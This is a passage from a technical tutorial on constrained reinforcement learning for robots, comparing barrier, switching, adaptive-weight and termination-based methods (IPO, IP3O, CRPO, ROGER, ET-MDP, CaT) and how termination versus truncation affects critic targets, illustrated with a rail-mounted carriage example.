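where J_R is the expected return and t sets the steepness. As the cost approaches the budget, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The effect is the same as a penalty with a weight of 1 / (t × (d − J_C)), so halving the unused part of the budget doubles the price. Unlike the barrier on the carriage's position in the table above, which works at every step, this one limits only an average.

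Kim and colleagues tested different values of t while capping the time joints could spend outside their chosen ranges at 2.5%. With t at 10, the joints were outside these ranges 0.4% of the time, but the robot followed commands less well. The share rose to 1.5% with t at 100 and 2.3% with t at 1,000, and at 1,000 the body's unwanted motion exceeded the separate limit set for it. The team then set t to 100 for all seven of their robots.

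The logarithm is undefined once the cost exceeds the budget, as it usually does for an untrained policy. Kim and colleagues therefore loosen the budget temporarily. If the budget is 25 and the current cost is 100, they set the limit for the next update at 100.5 and lower it as the policy improves. This keeps the barrier defined, but the robot far exceeds its real budget early in training. A budget of zero is also impossible, because it leaves no room for the barrier to rise.

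This probably explains why two careful comparisons rank the methods differently. Kim and colleagues, who allowed small budgets, found that IPO performed the task better than P3O and stayed further from the limits. Lee and colleagues wanted no violations. In their tests, IPO earned the highest task reward of the constrained methods but had 1.33 violations per episode, compared with 0.49 for the rescaled version of P3O.

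A more recent method, *incrementally penalised proximal policy optimisation* (IP3O), keeps the idea of acting early but removes the infinite wall. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let x be the cost minus the budget and multiply a penalty factor η by

x, if x is zero or more
α(exp(x/α) − 1), if x is below zero

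Above the budget, this is an ordinary penalty proportional to the excess. Below it, the value is negative, so the policy receives a small bonus, capped at α times η. Without that cap, a robot could earn more reward by staying well below the budget than by doing its task. The slope is the same on both sides of the budget, which avoids the sudden change that makes some methods unstable there.

Hazra and colleagues' first theorem generalises the penalty calculation. For their method to solve the original constrained problem, η must be at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier at the solution. In practice, nobody knows this multiplier before training. A second theorem bounds the error from their approximations, but the bound grows with η, so choosing a very large η to be safe has a drawback here too.

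They tested IP3O in simulation on running robots, navigation tasks and simple vehicles. Over whole groups of tasks, it had the lowest violations in two groups and came close to the best in a third. However, they used a different α for each group, and violations became frequent when they reduced α from 0.5 to 0.1. They also describe IPO as penalising the policy only after it has broken a constraint. This contradicts the formula above, in which the barrier acts only inside the budget, and Kim and colleagues credit the barrier's slope there for the extra distance their policies kept from the limits.

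### Switching between the task and the limit

Xu and colleagues' own algorithm, *constraint-rectified policy optimisation* (CRPO), has no multiplier to wait for. Before each update, it estimates every cost from the latest batch. If all of them are within budget plus a small tolerance, it takes a step that improves the task reward. Otherwise, it ignores the reward and takes a step that reduces a cost that is over the limit. If several are over, it can reduce any one of them.

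In theory, CRPO's excess cost shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T updates, compared with 1/T^¼ for the best earlier result on primal-dual methods with neural networks. Halving the excess takes four times as many updates with CRPO and sixteen times as many with the older approach. These are upper bounds under idealised conditions. They apply to a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check, not to the policies that failed it, which the robot also had to run. In two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, the costs fell below their limits much faster with CRPO than with a multiplier.

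The difference is large for the carriage. CRPO would still need one batch of ten episodes, or about 100 crossings, to detect the problem and make its first correction. Every update after that would work only on reducing the crossings.

Xu and colleagues found that the tolerance hardly mattered over a wide range. It mattered more for Lee and colleagues, who were aiming for zero violations on a legged robot. Tightening the threshold from 0.2 to 0.01 reduced the violations from 7.4 to 0.96 per episode, but it also reduced the task reward from 25.0 to 22.3. The tolerance seems much easier to choose when the budget leaves some room.

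### ROGER: weights that follow the robot's state

All of these methods adjust the price after looking at a batch of episodes. *Reward-Oriented Gains via Embodied Regulation* (ROGER) also varies it within the episode, according to how close the robot usually comes to its limits at that moment in its stride. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, designed it for robots that learn on hardware. Let pᵢ be the estimated penalty for limit i, such as the body's tilt in radians, and τᵢ its threshold. The method first calculates

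Δ = min{ Σ (pᵢ/τᵢ)², 1 }

It then multiplies the task reward by 1 − Δ and divides the remaining weight, Δ, among the penalties in proportion to (pᵢ/τᵢ)². The estimate combines the average of recent episodes with three standard deviations to allow for exploration noise.

For example, a robot might have thresholds of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) for both roll, its sideways tilt, and pitch, its forward or backward tilt. If its estimated roll is 0.1 radians and its pitch is zero, Δ is 0.25, so the task reward keeps three quarters of its weight. At a roll of 0.15 and a pitch of 0.1, the task reward keeps only 19%. Once either angle reaches 0.2, the task reward has zero weight and the algorithm optimises only for reducing the tilt. The rule resembles a gradual version of CRPO's switch. The designer has to choose thresholds, which have a physical meaning, but no penalty weights.

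Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong compared ROGER with other methods on a simulated Unitree B1, a four-legged robot weighing 60 kg. The task reward was forward speed, and the penalties were the roll and pitch angles. After a search for its best settings, each method trained for 500 short episodes, with at least ten repetitions. The table shows the probability that the robot broke the tilt limit during training, estimated from a smoothed distribution of the angles.

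| Method | Weight on the penalties | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | None | Probability 0.85 |
| Barriers near the limit | Fixed | Probability 0.16 to 0.60 |
| PDO | Lagrange multiplier | Probability 0.02 |
| Fixed penalty | Tuned, then fixed | 3 in 25,000 steps |
| CRPO | Switches between 0 and 1 | 0 in 25,000 steps |
| ROGER | Rises with the tilt | 1 in 50,000 steps |

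The last three are too close for such small counts to separate them, and a well-tuned fixed penalty is among them. What distinguished ROGER was speed. Its final policies walked at about 0.6 m/s, as fast as those trained on the task reward alone, while the fixed penalty and CRPO both reached about 0.3 m/s. (The paper calls this an improvement of 50%, although the rounded speeds imply 100%.)

The fixed penalty worked well only after the search over weights. With low weights, the robot often fell during training, and with high ones it walked slowly. On hardware, the search would have caused those falls. No setting of PDO kept the tilt within its limit throughout training, which is consistent with the delay in the multiplier. The poor result for the barriers is more surprising. One likely reason is that the fixed penalty in this comparison penalised even small tilts, whereas the barriers had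 no effect until the robot was close to the limit, where one more random variation could push it over.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite about 1,300 violations per 1,000 episodes for a quadruped trained with IPO and about 960 for one trained with CRPO to show why a new method was needed. Their source is *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), the published version of Lee and colleagues' study, which covers five algorithms and three robot models. The figures agree with the 1.33 and 0.96 violations per episode in the 2023 preprint, which counts how often finished policies exceeded a joint speed limit in simulation. Because these are neither falls nor violations during training, they can't be compared with ROGER's record of tilt during learning. The spread around each average is also larger than the average itself, so the figures don't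 show that CRPO is safer than IPO.

In the hardware test, a B1 started from a standing position with no walking skill. It never fell in five trials, each of which ran for 300 episodes and took almost an hour including resets. It walked at 0.1 m/s after about ten minutes and at 0.3 m/s after about 40 minutes, which matched the simulation at the same stage. Its roll and pitch stayed below the threshold throughout. Around episode 220 of one trial, the body began to rock. ROGER moved weight from speed to the tilt penalties, and within about five episodes the rocking had lessened, though the robot lost some speed. The robot also learned in separate runs on gravel, on a lubricated board, on uneven steps and with a shifting load, although on the steps it had to start from a prepared gait.

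Other parts of the set-up also helped. The controller produced smooth rhythmic movements, and its random variations changed once per episode rather than at every time step, which avoids the jerking that ordinary exploration noise causes. An earlier six-legged robot had learned to walk without falling using the same controller and a reward for speed alone, thanks to its extra legs. The B1 also dragged a 15 kg wheeled frame with slack ropes, which would catch it if it fell but did not support it while it walked. The five trials show that ROGER can work on hardware, but not how many falls it prevented, because no other method was run on the real robot.

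In simulations of a one-legged hopper, ROGER reduced average tilt from 5.1 to 2.1 degrees and torque by 57% compared with the standard reward. The robot also hopped further, but it still fell during training. Its expected tilt was within the limit, but a hopper can go from upright to falling in a few steps, which is too fast for a change of weights to prevent. Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, exceeded its pitch limit an estimated 4.7% of the time during training with ROGER and almost never with CRPO.

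Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong assume that the best policy has penalties close to zero, that the robot's state does not change abruptly, and that the policy does not change abruptly from one update to the next. Under these conditions, and with a single penalty, they prove that the penalty does not grow when it is near its threshold or when the task reward has stopped changing. They have no strict guarantee between these two cases. The proof also assumes that learning never reduces the total reward, which real training with random exploration does not ensure. The method failed on the simulated B1 when they raised the learning rate far enough.

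The first assumption would not hold for the carriage. A robot that walks well also stays level, but the carriage has to move near the end of the rail to reach a target at 0.70 m. With position as the penalty and a threshold of 0.80 m, ROGER would give the task reward only 23% of the weight at that target. The other 77% would go to the penalty, which pushes the carriage back towards the centre.

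## Ending the episode when a limit is crossed

A penalty on position competes with the task on every step that the carriage spends near the end of the rail. A termination rule leaves the reward unchanged until the carriage crosses a threshold, then ends the episode. The designer does not have to choose a penalty weight, but a robot that crosses the limit still loses the rewards it would have gone on to earn. The size of that loss is easy to get wrong because the designer never specifies it directly.

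### The value that termination removes

Suppose the carriage earns a reward of 1 on every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

If the episode ends when the carriage crosses the threshold, the carriage loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards, which has the same effect as a penalty of 100.

This is enough to discourage the behavior in the previous section's example, where the run earned 0.2 more per step by staying close to the end of the rail but crossed the threshold on 1% of steps. A cautious run that earns 1 per step is worth 100. The close run earns 1.2 per step but has a 1% chance of ending at each step, so it is worth only 1.2 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 60. If the cautious run earned 0.2 per step and the close run 0.4, however, both would be worth about 20. Termination would then remove only 20, which is the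 break-even penalty calculated earlier.

Doubling every reward also doubles the reward lost to termination, so the balance between task and limit stays the same, whereas a fixed penalty has to be rescaled by hand. Like a penalty, termination doesn't rule out rare crossings. If the close run crosses the threshold on one step in 10,000, it is worth about 119, and the policy with the highest return will cross about every three minutes.

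The deterrent is also weakest at the start of training. The critic's estimate of future reward is low while the policy is unskilled, so the estimated loss from ending an episode is small when the robot crosses its limits most often.

### When ending early pays

The sign of the reward can reverse the effect. A natural way to make the carriage hurry is to give it −1 for every step until it reaches the target. If the trip takes 50 steps, the return is

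−(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴⁹) = −39.5

A carriage that starts beside the threshold and crosses it on the first step gets a total reward of −1. That is now 38.5 more than it would get by not crossing, so the algorithm will learn to cross.

Designers can create such a reward by accident when they add many penalties. A robot that hasn't learned its task gets little task reward and is penalized for jerky movements, high torques and tilt, so its total is often negative. In *AGILE*, a workflow for training humanoids, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) call the resulting policy "suicidal" and say its symptom is that the average episode length collapses to almost nothing.

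One fix is to shift the rewards until they are positive. Adding 2 to each step turns −1 into +1 and restores the loss of 100. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for learning locomotion from human motion, includes a constant reward for every step survived for this purpose. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) goes further and makes every term in the reward non-negative. The designer adds a bounded reward for using little power and moving smoothly, instead of subtracting a penalty p for power use or abrupt commands. This reward could be e⁻ᵖ, which is 1 when p is zero and falls towards zero as p grows.

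The shift can discourage the robot from reaching the target if doing so also ends the episode. With +1 per step, a carriage that arrives after 50 steps collects 39.5, while one that wanders around the middle of the rail forever collects 100. The designer can avoid this by letting the episode continue at the target, with a higher reward there. A robot may also learn only to collect the survival reward. In one experiment in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017), a simulated one-legged hopper trained without discounting learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for remaining upright.

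The other fix is an explicit penalty on termination. If a policy can finish the 50-step trip, a penalty of 40 makes crossing at once worse than finishing. But an untrained carriage that never finds the target has a return of −100, so it still does better by crossing at once and taking the penalty. The designer therefore has to make the penalty large enough for the worst policy that training is likely to produce, which here means about 100.

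*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) provides a general way to calculate it. Treat the crossing as a state that the robot never leaves, with a reward of −C on every step. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action leads to a crossing within H steps. The robot that takes it can earn at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever, while a robot that stays safe earns at least r_min forever. The safe choice is always better if

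C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

A carriage that can no longer stop hits the end of the rail within about 16 steps. With rewards between −1 and 0, C must exceed 1 / 0.99¹⁶, or 1.17 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of about 117. The bound is cautious because it compares the best possible unsafe run with the worst possible safe one. It also assumes that each action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe. Designers who don't know the range of rewards can estimate the penalty during training. *ROSARL* (2023) does this, and replaces the reward with the latest estimate whenever the robot enters an unsafe state.

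Many teams simply choose a large termination penalty. In *Bridging the Gap* (2026), Sabatini, Li and Hutter trained simulated humanoids with a penalty of 200 for a failure. One of them, the Unitree H1, earned at most 2 per step for following its speed and turning commands, so a fall cancelled 100 steps of perfect tracking. Their four-legged robots had no termination penalty.

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) used both repairs in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a safety filter, a program that corrects another controller's commands, with penalties for breaking limits and for changing the commands too much. To keep the filter from ending episodes early to escape these penalties, they added a reward for every step survived and a penalty for any episode that ended in a severe violation. In 100 simulated episodes of balancing a pole on a cart, with the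 strongest noise in the commands, their filter allowed no violations, while a neural network also trained by reinforcement learning allowed violations on 9.56% of steps. The comparison was designed to test the filter's structure, so it doesn't show how much either repair contributed.

*AGILE* describes fixed termination penalties as fragile, since the right size changes as the critic's estimates change. Its method instead adds the critic's discounted estimate at the end of the episode, as though the robot had carried on, and then subtracts a fixed offset for a fall. The method first rescales rewards to a standard spread, which allows the same offset of 5 for every task. On a humanoid learning to stand up, this produced fewer bad endings than a hand-tuned penalty and varied less between five training runs. The method relies on the critic's estimate for the state in which the robot failed,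 so errors in that estimate can feed back into training. The offset can feed back too, and *AGILE* calculates that with a discount factor of 0.99, an offset of 5 can grow to an effective shift of 500.

### Termination and truncation

An episode can also end for reasons unrelated to the robot's behaviour, most often because time has run out. This is *truncation*. The recording stops, but the robot could have gone on earning reward. Pardo and colleagues set out how the critic should treat each case. Let y be the value towards which the algorithm moves the critic's estimate, r the reward on the last step, s′ the state the robot ended in and V the critic's estimate of the return from there:

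| How the episode ended | Critic's target |
|---|---|
| Termination | y = r |
| Truncation | y = r + γV(s′) |

After a truncation, the critic computes its target the same way it does on every ordinary step. With a reward of 1, a next state worth 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 after a termination and 100 after a truncation, so a wrong flag puts the target for that step off by 99.

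Treating time limits as failures is a common mistake. If every episode lasts 300 steps and the critic doesn't receive the elapsed time as an input, roughly one update in 300 sets the value of future rewards to zero. When these updates fall evenly across the robot's states, the critic's value estimate settles at about 75 instead of 100. In Pardo and colleagues' tests on simulated walking and hopping robots, the correct rule performed much better. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, a hopper kept going for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) confirmed the benefit, which was largest for robots that often reached the time limit.

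The time limit is sometimes a real part of the task, and the policy then needs the remaining time as an input, but this can lead it to act unsafely near the end. When Pardo and colleagues gave a simulated hopper 300 steps and a clock, it learned to throw itself forwards just before the end to gain a little distance. The simulator resets the hopper before it lands, but a real robot would crash, so a time limit used only for convenience in training shouldn't become part of the task on hardware.

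Algorithms that store and reuse old data are attractive for real robots because they need fewer trials, but they are particularly sensitive to time-outs wrongly flagged as failures. As the policy improves, it reaches the time limit in different places, so the old records of failures no longer match what happens. In a small maze task, Pardo and colleagues found that handling time limits correctly made learning much faster and almost independent of how much old data the algorithm kept.

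Many simulators reset the robot as soon as an episode ends and return the first state of the next episode. A critic that uses this state as s′ would assign a carriage at 0.75 m the value of starting again from the centre. Sabatini and colleagues therefore store the state from just before the reset, along with separate flags for failures and timeouts. They recalculate V(s′) whenever they reuse the data, because a saved estimate would soon be out of date.

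### A halt near the end of the rail

Suppose the carriage is holding position at a target 0.75 m from the centre, inside its 0.80 m threshold, and earning 1 per step. The operator halts the run to move a cable. The carriage has not crossed the threshold, so this is a truncation, and the critic's target stays at 100.

If the program records every press of the stop button as a failure, the critic's training target is 1. Its estimate then drops for 0.75 m and also for nearby positions, because a neural network generalises. After a few such halts, the policy may start to avoid a safe part of the rail, including the target position. Training runs on real robots are short, so a few wrong records can matter.

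Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, isolated this effect on a simulated lunar lander. They fine-tuned an existing policy while a simulated supervisor stopped some of the flights. They set the extra reward to zero throughout, so the policy should not have changed. But when they recorded the stops as terminations, the policy learned to avoid being stopped, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. They solved this by recording each stop as a truncation with an explicit penalty of 1, which let them choose the size of the deterrent.

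The opposite mistake is to record a real failure as a timeout. Suppose the carriage crosses 0.80 m at full speed, a fail-safe stops it and the program records a truncation. The critic's target then includes V(s′) for a carriage at about 0.81 m. Any episode that crosses the threshold ends there, so no data from beyond it corrects that estimate. The network extrapolates from positions just inside the threshold, where the value is about 100, and so estimates that crossing is as good as staying inside. Unless the reward contains a separate penalty, nothing trains the policy to brake.

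Sometimes neither record is right. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around a track. After a collision, a separate controller backed the car away from the wall, and it drove on. Recording the collision as a termination discards all the reward that the car goes on to earn, which Honda and colleagues call a "hidden collision penalty". Recording it as an ordinary timeout treats the recovery as instantaneous. Their method counts the future but discounts it by the time the recovery takes:

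y = r + γᴸV(s′)

Here s′ is the state after recovery and L is the number of steps until the learned policy is driving again. In one simulated course, recovery took 38 steps on average. A collision then reduces the future return by about a third, in addition to the collision penalty in the reward. The faster the car recovers, the more ending the episode overstates the loss.

They also used reward centring, which subtracts a running average from the rewards to steady the critic when episodes have no natural end. The table gives the share of test runs that ended in a collision on three simulated courses.

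| Treatment of collisions in training | Short indoor track | Moscow circuit | Oschersleben circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 70% | 87% | 73% |
| Timeout | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Discounted by recovery time | 50% | 97% | 93% |
| Discounted by recovery time, with reward centring | 3% | 30% | 33% |

Timeouts made the car too aggressive even though the reward already penalised collisions. Discounting by recovery time did not clearly improve on termination until the team added reward centring. On the real car, the full method averaged 2.0 m/s and termination averaged 1.4 m/s, with one training run each.

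Honda and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the returns it was meant to predict, and found the likely reason a larger hidden penalty led to so many collisions. With termination, the true return falls almost to zero just before an impact. The neural network smoothed out this sharp drop, so its estimates were least accurate at the edge, where the car most needed them. Increasing the loss at the limit therefore doesn't help if the critic can't represent it.

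All this applies only when a collision is harmless. The car's track had walls of flexible hose, and the method doesn't cover failures the robot can't recover from. The carriage's end stops are solid, so hitting one should count as a termination.

### The early-terminated Markov decision process

The 0.80 m threshold is a less obvious case because a carriage at 0.81 m can still physically brake, return and earn more reward. Pardo and colleagues recommend counting future reward unless the environment itself ended the episode, which would make this crossing a truncation. A designer who records it as a termination changes the task so that nothing beyond the threshold has any value.

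Sun and colleagues made this change formal in 2021. They start from a constrained Markov decision process, with its separate cost and budget, and turn it into an ordinary learning problem called an *early-terminated Markov decision process* (ET-MDP):

1. The program keeps a running total of the cost in each episode.
2. While the total is within budget, the robot moves and earns rewards as before.
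3. When the total exceeds the budget, the robot enters an added end state, receives a termination reward r_e and the episode stops.

Any standard algorithm can then train on the new problem, with no multiplier or second critic for the cost. Their Proposition 1 states that the best policy is the same in both problems if r_e is low enough. A policy that stays within budget never reaches the end state, so it earns the same reward in both. In the new problem, any policy that exceeds the budget earns only its rewards up to that step plus r_e, which is less than the best safe policy earns if r_e is low enough.

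This again depends on the termination penalty, r_e. In the maze task, each step earned a reward of −0.1 and an episode lasted 32 steps, so a robot that never found the target scored −3.2. Stepping into the forbidden area at once would have scored higher unless r_e was below about −3.1. The value used was −10 in the maze and −1 in the other tasks. In theory, any value below the required level gives the same best policy, but in the experiments lower values produced more cautious policies, with fewer violations and slightly less reward.

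The proof also assumes that an action always has the same result. On a real robot, noise gives almost every useful policy some chance of crossing a limit, so r_e can be too small or too large, like any other penalty.

Ending episodes early should also save data, since the robot spends no time learning about states it should never enter. Sun and colleagues measure this with *regret*, the total reward lost during training compared with the best policy from the start. If S is the number of states and S_c the number of forbidden ones, they show that the worst-case regret without early termination is larger by a factor of at least

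S / (S − S_c + 1)

Dividing the carriage's rail into 1,000 positions, 200 of them beyond the thresholds, would give a modest saving, a factor of about 1.25. The result strictly applies only where a robot can never leave a forbidden state once it enters, which isn't true of the rail. Shorter episodes save further steps, but on hardware they also mean more resets, which an operator may mind more than a few wasted seconds of driving.

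All the experiments were in simulation. For the main tests, the team added a recurrent network, which summarises the last few steps, to a standard algorithm called TD3. In ten attempts at each maze, this combination succeeded ten times on the easy version and eight times on the hard one. None of the three alternatives, which included a Lagrange multiplier, succeeded more than four times on the easy maze or twice on the hard one. Three navigation tasks allowed some violations, but the team still ended the episode at the first one. The resulting policies earned the most reward of the methods tested and kept violations low. On one of these tasks, ending at the first violation worked better than tracking how much violation was still allowed.

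Early termination made the biggest difference for three simulated walking and hopping robots. None learned to move properly when episodes continued after a fall, with or without the recurrent network, and all three learned when a fall ended the episode. A fallen robot produces large amounts of useless data, so here ending the episode helped with learning the task as well as with safety.

### States the robot never visits

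A strict termination rule can leave the robot with too little experience. An untrained policy crosses a limit within a few steps, the episode ends and the next one starts from the same place. Sun and colleagues call this *limited state visitation*. In a maze with forbidden borders, a robot moving at random covered far less ground when touching a border ended the episode than when it could carry on. They used a recurrent network to help the policy generalise from the few states it visited to others. This network clearly outperformed plain TD3 when every episode started in the centre of the maze.

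Starting episodes from varied positions is a simpler remedy, and Pardo and colleagues recommend it for training with short episodes. A simulator can place the carriage anywhere on the rail at any speed, but on hardware somebody has to put it there. The *AGILE* team instead supports a simulated humanoid with artificial forces, like a harness, so that it stays up long enough to discover useful movements. The forces fade over the first 2,000 training iterations. In five runs, this support led to a higher final reward and less variation.

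A deeper problem is that the robot gets no practice beyond the limit. Sun and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robot starts inside a ring of forbidden ground, the target lies outside, and the budget allows one crossing. If each episode ends at the first violation, the robot never gets outside the ring and can't learn to reach the target. Tracking the budget, so that the first crossing doesn't end the episode, solves this problem.

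For the carriage, the gap matters when something pushes it past 0.80 m after training. The policy never acted from 0.85 m during training, so it was never rewarded for coming back from there. Its network will still output a motor command by extrapolating from the positions it was trained on, and that command may drive the carriage further out.

*Stubborn* (2026), a training method for humanoids, makes termination random. While the body's height or orientation is too far from the reference movement, each step has a fixed probability of ending the episode. The risk stops if the robot gets back within the thresholds. With a probability of 10% per step, a robot that stayed outside them would have ten steps on average, and more than 20 about 12% of the time. Some episodes therefore last long enough for the robot to recover and for the algorithm to learn from the recovery. The higher the probability,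 the closer the method comes to ending the episode immediately, but if it is too low, the data fills with robots lying on the floor.

This kind of practice should take place in a simulator, where the carriage can go past 0.80 m thousands of times and even hit the end stop. On the real rail, a policy trained under a strict rule should stop controlling the motor at the threshold, because it has never learned what to do beyond it.

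## Terminations that depend on how badly a limit is broken

An all-or-nothing rule treats a carriage 1 mm past its threshold the same as one 15 cm past it, and gives the robot no practice at coming back. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a graded alternative for legged robots, called constraints as terminations. The robot keeps moving after a violation but loses a share of the reward it could still earn, and the share grows with the size of the violation.

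### From a violation to a lost share of reward

The algorithm calculates this share, δ, for every step in the training data:

1. It subtracts each limit from the measured quantity to get the size of the violation, c. If the robot is within the limit, c is zero.
2. It divides c by a scale, m, which is a moving average of the largest violation of that limit in each batch of data. Any result above 1 counts as 1.
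3. It multiplies the result by a cap, p, the largest share that breaking this limit can remove.
4. It takes the highest value across all the limits.

As a formula, this is

δ = max over all limits i of pᵢ × min(cᵢ / mᵢ, 1)

Suppose the carriage is at 0.82 m, 2 cm past its threshold. If the scale is 10 cm and the cap is 25%, δ is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%. If the motor also exceeds its torque limit by a tenth of that limit's scale, the torque violation alone would give 2.5%, so δ stays at 5%, the larger of the two.

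Dividing by the scale removes the units, so the designer doesn't need separate weights for metres and newton metres. It also tightens the rule as the policy improves. Once the largest violations have shrunk to about 4 cm, the same 2 cm excess gives a δ of 12.5%. Chane-Sane and colleagues average the scale over batches because training was slightly less stable when they used only the latest maximum.

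Taking the highest value lets a designer add limits without the losses adding up, and their robot had more than 60 limits. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* points out a drawback, which is that a robot loses no more for breaking several limits at once than for the worst violation alone.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set the cap at 100% for hard limits, which covered foot force and collisions of the body or knees. All other limits were soft, and their cap rose from 5% to 25% during training to leave room for early exploration. Even with a cap of 100%, a small violation can remove only part of the future reward. If a foot exceeds its 50 N limit by 5 N and the scale is 50 N, δ is 10%. The full cap applies only to violations at least as large as the scale, or to yes-or-no events, such as a collision that the program records as 0 or 1.

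Once the program has calculated δ, two lines of the training code change:

rewards ← rewards × (1 − δ)
dones ← δ

The "done" flag normally tells the critic whether an episode terminated, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Here it can be a fraction. (One sentence in the paper describes multiplying the rewards by δ, but the algorithm and the main formula both use 1 − δ.) For a single step, the critic's target becomes

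y = (1 − δ) × (r + γV(s′))

This is the ordinary target when δ is 0, but when δ is 1 the robot loses the reward for the current step and all later rewards.

Mathematically, δ is a probability of termination, but the program never draws a random number to decide whether to stop, and it doesn't reset the robot. A carriage at 0.82 m continues from there, so the algorithm gets data on whether it moved back or further out in the next few steps. Since δ falls as the carriage moves back, the algorithm can learn that moving back is worthwhile.

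The losses compound over time. The method maximises

E[ Σₜ ( Πₖ₌₀…ₜ γ(1 − δₖ) ) rₜ ]

where Π multiplies together the factors for every step up to t. With a reward of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and no violations, the sum is 0.99 / (1 − 0.99), or 99. (It is one less than the 100 in the previous section because this formula also discounts the first reward.) If δ is 5% on every step, each factor falls to 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, and the sum is 0.9405 / (1 − 0.9405), or about 16. A single violation with the same δ costs only 5% of what remains, so the carriage would keep about 94. The rule is therefore lenient towards a brief excursion and severe towards staying out. After 14 consecutive steps beyond the threshold, or 0.28 seconds, less than half of the carriage's later reward still counts.

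### Results in simulation and on a real robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with twelve joints, whose motors should not exert more than 3 newton metres of torque. In simulation, 4,096 copies of the robot learned to follow speed commands on flat ground, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. The table shows averages over four training runs.

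| Method | Task reward | Time with any joint over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| All-or-nothing termination | 0 | Not applicable |
| CaT with every cap at 100% | 0 | Not applicable |

The two zeros probably result from the number of limits. If an untrained robot kept within each of 60 limits on 95% of steps, and the violations were independent, it would be within all of them on only about 5% of steps. An all-or-nothing rule would then remove nearly all its reward before it learned anything. Ending the episode worked well for the simulated walkers in the previous section, but there falling was the only violation.

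N-P3O is the team's own version of the penalty method with rescaled estimates. It struggled to learn until the team turned two of the constraints, on the timing and number of foot contacts, into rewards, so the two methods did not solve exactly the same problem. The team also made N-P3O's costs proportional to the excess. Lee and colleagues found that proportional costs led to more frequent small violations than fixed ones. This may explain a little of the gap between 8% and 0.5%, but that gap is much larger than the one they found.

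The researchers then took policies trained on rough simulated terrain and ran them on the real Solo-12 with no further learning. The robot attempted each obstacle 40 times. One version rewarded the robot for following the speed command, while the other counted failing to follow it as a violation. The figures in brackets show how long any joint was over the torque limit.

| Obstacle | Speed command as a reward | Speed command as a constraint |
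|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% success (0.08%) | 97.5% success (0.5%) |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% (0.3%) | 85% (1.8%) |
| Slope | 97.5% (0.3%) | 95% (1.2%) |
| Platform as high as the robot's body | 77.5% (1.1%) | 85% (3.4%) |
| Average | 79.4% (0.5%) | 90.6% (1.7%) |

When the command was a reward term, the robot often would not climb the stairs sideways. Making the command a constraint mostly fixed this, but more than tripled the torque violations.

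The choice of limits mattered even more. Some limits governed style, such as keeping the body level, and normally applied only on flat ground. Enforcing them everywhere cut success to 34.4% and raised torque violations to 3.7%. A robot has to tilt to climb a platform, so the limit on tilting conflicted with the task.

These results show that the robot still mostly stayed within the torque limit after the move from simulation to hardware. The team ran no other algorithm on the real robot, so the results don't show that CaT beats other methods there. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot's position, which the software used to work out the height of the ground around it.

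### A survival probability over a random horizon

Chane-Sane and colleagues say CaT bounds the probability of a violation, but the designer never specifies that bound. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) work out which problem this family of methods solves.

Imagine that every run has a random length. After each step, it ends with probability 1 − γ. For the carriage that is 1%, so an average run lasts 100 steps, or two seconds. At each step there is also a chance δ that the run "fails", and a failed run never recovers. The problem is then to

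maximise E[ B × r_T ]  subject to  P(B = 1) ≥ ρ

where T is the last step of the run, r_T is the reward on that step, B is 1 if the run has not failed by then and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the lowest acceptable probability of survival. Failure here is only a device in the mathematics. It doesn't mean that the robot has fallen or broken. A carriage with a δ of 5% on every step has a survival probability of 16%, which is why its value fell to 16% of the original 99.

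This differs from a cost budget because the robot cannot save up an allowance of violations to use later. The method also gives no guarantee at any particular step, since it discourages actions with a high δ but does not forbid them. The random horizon is also short, so a policy can have a high survival probability over two seconds and still break a limit several times an hour.

The analysis also explains the constant survival reward from the previous section. If the survival constraint has a fixed Lagrange multiplier η, the problem becomes the original one with η added to the reward on every step. Adding a constant therefore makes survival more important relative to the task. If the reward is 1 minus the effort, for example, the 1 already acts as a survival bonus.

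Milosevic and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid with 22 muscles. A policy trained on 1 minus effort had a survival probability of 69%, and one trained for survival alone reached 68%. The bonus already in the reward seems to have been enough in this case. A designer who needs a particular value of ρ still has to adjust η during training.

Their theory assumes a fixed rule for δ, whereas CaT's scale changes as the policy improves. Their experiments also used a different rule, which multiplies each step's reward by exp(−λc), where c is the total violation on that step and λ sets the severity. The program stores the raw violations and recalculates this factor whenever it reuses old data. The approach can therefore use the data-efficient algorithms that suit real robots, although all the tests were in simulation.

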